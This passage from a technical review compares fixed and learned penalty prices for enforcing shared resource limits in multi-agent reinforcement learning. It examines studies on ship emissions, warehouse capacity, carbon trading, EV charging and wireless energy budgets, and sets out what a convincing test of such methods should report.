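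None of these direct comparisons between fixed and learned multipliers involved several agents under a shared limit. The coordination-graph experiment, in which the researchers set the penalty by hand, provides some evidence for teams. Its three agents stayed fairly safe across a twentyfold range of penalties, which suggests that a rough guess can be enough when the aim is to make collisions rare rather than to use exactly the amount a limit allows.

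A fixed penalty is appropriate when the designer already knows the right price. For example, if a shipping company can buy as many emission allowances as it needs at a market price, a fixed penalty at that price describes its problem exactly, because each extra tonne costs it that amount. A multiplier that enforces a cap would solve a different problem. Ramirez and colleagues also accept penalties for soft preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold.

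A designer with only a rough estimate of the right penalty can use it as the starting value of a learned multiplier. For the three plants with a step size of 0.2, starting at 1.8 instead of 0 reduces total overuse during training from 10 units to 1. Starting at 2.2 avoids overuse, but the plants leave a total of 1 unit unused while the multiplier falls to 2.

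## Tests on emission caps and capacity limits

Alqithami's simulated fleet of 50 vessels closely matches the shipping example, but a test on this fleet must measure emissions to show that the cap held.

### Fifty ships under an emission cap

Alqithami divides control between two layers. A high-level policy periodically sets routes, arrival times and an emission budget for each vessel. A low-level policy chooses speeds and requests berths and cranes every hour.

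The emission price changes at every step instead of once per batch of episodes. If B is the cap for an episode of T steps and eₜ is the fleet's emissions at step t, the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + ηₜ (eₜ − B/T)),

with a step size ηₜ that shrinks like 1/√(t + 1). For example, with a cap of 100 tonnes over 50 steps, the price rises after any step with more than 2 tonnes. Each vessel pays this price on the whole fleet's emissions. It also pays for any use above berth and crane capacity, at port prices that can only rise.

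A fairness term lowers every vessel's reward when costs are unequal. One measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all vessels bear the same cost and close to 1 when one vessel bears nearly all of it. The weight on the fairness term grows, up to a maximum, while inequality is above a target.

Training lasted 1,200 episodes of 50 steps, with three random seeds. Each step is an hour, so an episode covers about two days, which is too short to test whether ships can spread their emissions over a year.

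In the abstract, Alqithami reports "up to 15% lower emissions" and 12% higher throughput than earlier methods. But Alqithami states in the results section that the emissions logs were missing, and the emissions columns in both performance tables are empty. The results section also gives no throughput figures and no count of violations of the cap or the port limits. It therefore provides no evidence that emissions fell or that the cap held.

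The fairness results are weak too. The average Gini coefficient was 0.124, compared with 0.225 for SOTO, a fairness method without an emission cap. The 45 percent improvement in the abstract comes from this comparison. The standard deviation between runs was 0.143, the same as for three runs with scores of 0, 0.09 and 0.28, and SOTO's was 0.126. With three runs of each method, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.11, slightly more than the difference itself.

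A fleet can have a low Gini coefficient and still perform badly. A version built on another learning algorithm, QMIX, had a perfect Gini coefficient of 0 but by far the worst return, −1,623 compared with −989 for the main version. Alqithami suspects that the QMIX version's policies had collapsed to a trivial solution.

Alqithami also states that total violations grow at most in proportion to √T. The proof requires a convex set of policies and an expected cost that is convex in the policy. Neural networks generally meet neither condition. The proof is a short sketch based on standard bounds. Those bounds usually let slack cancel violations, but the stated result counts only violations. Even if the result held, it would be a weak guarantee over 50 steps. If the constant in the bound were equal to one step's allowance, the fleet could exceed its cap by 14 percent and still satisfy the bound.

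### Predicting the price of warehouse capacity

The supply-chain study *Ready from Day 1*, by researchers at Amazon, does measure violations, which occur when total arrivals in a week exceed that week's capacity. Each product has its own ordering policy, which is already trained and takes the broadcast price of inbound capacity as an input.

A coordinator uses a neural network to predict prices for the next 26 weeks from the capacity plan and a summary of the current products. An ordinary price update would respond too late because goods arrive some time after they are ordered.

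The summary matters because products respond differently to a price. Suppose 1,000 products each cut their weekly orders by 2 units when the price rises by 1, so total orders fall by 2,000. If half of the products can't cut their orders, the total falls by only 1,000, even if total demand was the same before the price rose.

To build the summary, the network condenses the last 64 weeks of each product's history into a short list of numbers. It groups the products into ten bands by demand, then combines the bands using each band's share of products and of demand. During training, a simulator calculates how the ordering policies respond to the predicted prices. The training program then adjusts the network to reduce the squared excess over capacity.

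The researchers compared this network with one that sees only totals for the whole population. They also tested an indirect method that uses a model to forecast arrivals at given prices, then searches for prices that keep the forecast within capacity. The tests covered 50 one-year capacity plans. "Tight weeks" are those in which arrivals would have exceeded 90 percent of capacity without a price.

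| Method | Mean excess, all weeks | Mean excess, tight weeks | Tight weeks more than 10% over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted price, population summary | 1.6% | 3.1% | 10.4% |
| Predicted price, totals only | 2.0% | 3.7% | 14.2% |
| Search, population summary | 4.2% | 7.7% | 18.7% |
| Search, separate forecast for each product | 8.6% | 13.4% | 34.1% |

Even the best method exceeded capacity by more than 10% in about one in ten of the weeks when capacity was tight. That may be acceptable if a warehouse can hire extra trucks, but not if the limit is hard.

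The abstract's figure of 20 to 51 percent fewer violations matches the gains from the population summary in this table. The 51 percent applies to the search, the weaker method. Predicting the price directly helped more than adding the summary, since the direct method did better with totals alone than the search did with the full summary.

The main results do not include a run without a price or a run with the ordinary price update. They also don't give the profit at each violation rate, even though a coordinator could avoid most violations by setting prices so high that few products were ordered.

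The method scales well. A summary of about 20,000 sampled products was enough to set prices for 500,000.

The researchers also used real operating data, but only to test forecasts of total arrivals. When the real system ran with a target 20 percent below normal, the forecasts had an average error of 11.1 percent, compared with 13.3 and 18.1 percent for the two simpler models. A correction based on early real observations reduced the error to 6.9 percent. The researchers leave a real-world test of the predicted prices to future work.

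### Trading allowances instead of setting a price

A regulator can also fix the quantity of emissions and let trading set the price. Under cap-and-trade, the regulator issues a limited number of emission allowances, which firms can buy and sell.

Suppose the three plants that share a cap of 9 units each receive 3 free allowances. The first plant would gain 2.5 from a fourth unit, and the third would lose 1.5 by giving one up. If the third sells one allowance to the first for 2, both are better off by 0.5. The plants then use 4, 3 and 2 units, the same as under a learned price of 2. But the first plant pays only 2, to the third, whereas it would pay 8 if the plants were charged 2 for every unit.

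If no firm can emit without an allowance, the cap also holds from the first day, which it does not under a learned price that starts at zero.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Carbon Market Simulation with Adaptive Mechanism Design*, simulate such a market with five firms and a government agent over ten years. At the start of each year, the government decides how many of the remaining allowances to release and how to divide them. The firms can produce, invest in cleaner production or green energy projects, and trade allowances through bids and offers. The government agent's reward is

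production × equality × e^(−k × excess emissions),

where k sets the importance of excess emissions.

Firms in this simulation can exceed the cap by paying a penalty on emissions their allowances don't cover. The researchers kept this penalty constant in most experiments. Such a penalty limits the price of an allowance. If the three plants could pay 1.5 for each excess unit, none would pay 2 for an allowance, and they would use 10.5 units instead of 9.

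Wang and colleagues compared the learned policy with fixed rules that allocate allowances according to past emissions, emissions per unit of output or firm size. They report that the learned policy led to more production and higher total emissions, but fewer excess emissions. They did not report a violation rate or test a learned price on the same task.

The market is also very different from a real one. The researchers chose its settings without empirical data and do not endorse using the learned policies for policy making.

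### Car charging and power grids

Sajedi-Hosseini, Fujisawa and colleagues (2026), in *Power Setpoint Tracking for Large-Scale EV Charging*, report violations in much more detail. They simulate a district with 600 charging ports and 122 substations. The operator must follow a power profile it bought the day before, charge the cars sufficiently and avoid overloading any substation in any 15-minute interval. One neural network controls all the ports, so this tests a central controller, not 600 separate learners.

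The method updates its prices with proportional-integral control. The researchers compared it with the same network under fixed prices, with constrained policy optimization (CPO) and with Round-Robin, a simple rule that charges cars in turn and ignores substation limits. They trained each learning method with five seeds and tested every controller on the same 100 days:

| Controller | Overload per day | Days with an overload | Energy delivered per day |
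|---|---|---|---|
| Round-Robin | 3.59 kWh | 77% | 9,891 kWh |
| CPO | 0.0041 kWh | 3.4% | 1,269 kWh |
| Fixed prices | 0.0019 kWh | 0.6% | 11,514 kWh |
| Learned prices | 0.0017 kWh | 0.4% | 11,510 kWh |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 0 | 0% | 11,740 kWh |

The learned prices nearly eliminated overloads while delivering more energy than Round-Robin. Overloads occurred in two 15-minute intervals in 500 simulated days, and the larger was 3.2 kW, or 1.35 percent of the limit. The reported spread between seeds implies that both happened under the same trained policy, so the other four never overloaded a substation.

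CPO also had few overloads, but only because it barely charged the cars. Per unit of energy delivered, it caused about twenty times as much overload as the learned prices did. The researchers attribute the low charging to their particular setup, in which every policy update in the district was a recovery step that only reduced overload.

In the district, the fixed prices, which the researchers had set by hand without tuning, did as well as the learned ones. In a second test, with 20 ports on one 42-kilowatt transformer, the learned prices left cars slightly better charged at a similar level of overload. But in shorter training runs on this transformer, a lower pair of fixed prices served cars even better.

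Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues also tested a safety layer that scales down all charging rates proportionally whenever they would overload the transformer. It removed every overload on the single transformer and reduced the energy delivered by the learned policy by only 0.035 percent. With the same layer, Round-Robin also had no overloads and followed the purchased profile more closely than the learned policy, but left cars slightly less charged. The limit could thus be met without a learned price.

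The safety layer needs accurate measurements of the other load on the transformer. Without the layer, the learned policy depended on good data from the ports. When that data arrived 15 minutes late, the share of days with an overload rose from 0.6 to 22.6 percent.

In the building task of Cao and colleagues, the three buildings are allowed to exceed their grid cap by a total of 28.76 kWh over 719 steps. With learned shares of the penalty, the total excess averaged 28.73 kWh across three training runs, just within this budget, but the standard deviation was 7.48 kWh. Given that mean and standard deviation, at least one run must have had an excess of 33 kWh or more, or at least about 15 percent over the budget. By the same calculation, at least one run with equal shares exceeded the budget by 11 percent or more.

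In their inventory task, which had 400 agents, rejected orders exceeded one of the two caps even on average. That cap was 20.35 million, and the averages were 21.30 million with learned shares and 21.51 million with equal shares.

Other studies emphasise relative improvements. In *Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility* (2026), a multi-agent method with learned multipliers reduced voltage violations by about 45 percent over 100 test episodes, though a reduction of this size can still leave many.

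Some systems enforce the shared limit by design and use a multiplier for a different constraint. In *Safe and Sustainable Electric Bus Charging Scheduling with Constrained Hierarchical DRL*, Qi, Lei and colleagues (2025) simulate a bus station with fewer chargers than buses. A central policy assigns the chargers, so the buses cannot use more chargers than the station has. The learned multipliers limit the risk that a bus runs out of charge on its route.

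### Energy budgets in wireless networks

*Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (Jeong, Ko and Hong, 2026) tests limits that must hold in every run. In the main simulation, three base stations serve 20 mobile users for 10,000 steps. Each station has enough energy to be active 60 percent of the time, and each user may switch stations in at most 1.5 percent of steps. A switch happens only if a user requests a new station and that station accepts, so both groups of agents affect the same switching budget.

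The researchers compared two kinds of price, ordinary multipliers and virtual queues. Ordinary multipliers change only between training episodes. Virtual queues change during a run, and the agents observe them. Each queue starts every run at zero, rises when use is above the allowance per step and falls when it is below, so it works like an ordinary price update within a single run.

Neither kind of price enforced the budgets. When the trained policies were tested alone, at least 96 percent of runs broke a budget under every learning method. This figure is high partly because there are 23 budgets. If each had an independent 13 percent chance of being broken, about 96 percent of runs would break at least one. Jeong and colleagues therefore add a mask during operation, which turns off any station without enough energy and stops users from switching once they have used up their allowance. With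 the mask, no run breaks a budget.

After that, the price still affects how well the network works, because the mask shuts down stations that spend their energy too early, and users lose service. Two methods without learning left the network with no active station in 38 to 40 percent of steps, compared with 5 to 27 percent for the learning methods.

Virtual queues needed 10 training episodes, while most of the multiplier methods needed 70, and performed about as well in the main test. They did worse in runs of 2,000 steps, because the penalty had less time to rise before the energy ran out. For one pair of otherwise similar methods, the network had no active station in 16.4 percent of steps with queues and 5.4 percent with multipliers. Making the queue penalty eight times as large reduced the 16.4 percent to 8.3 percent.

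### What a convincing test should report

A report should give the limit in physical units alongside measured use, and specify whether the limit applies on average or at every step. It should also give the frequency of violations, their average size and the size of the worst one. The violation rate depends on the denominator. The two overloads in the charging district affected 0.4 percent of simulated days, but only about 0.00003 percent of all 15-minute intervals across the substations.

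A test report should give results for the final policy of each training run and list violations during training separately. If a mask or safety layer corrects the agents' actions, the report should give results with and without it.

Tests also need to report violation rates alongside reward and resource use, since agents can meet almost any limit by doing very little. Useful comparisons include the same agents without a limit, a well-tuned fixed price and the best schedule in hindsight. If the learned policy has a safety layer, a simple rule should be tested with the same layer.

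To be 95 percent confident that a policy violates a limit on fewer than 1 percent of days, a researcher needs about 300 independent test days without a violation. Testing five policies on the same 100 days provides less evidence than testing on 500 different days, because a difficult day can affect all five policies.

Tests of a shared limit should also change the number and mix of agents after training, delay the agents' information, and include some agents that ignore the price. Finally, a field test would have to show that learned prices keep actual use within a real limit. None of these studies ran such a test, but the warehouse study came closest with its forecasts of real arrivals.
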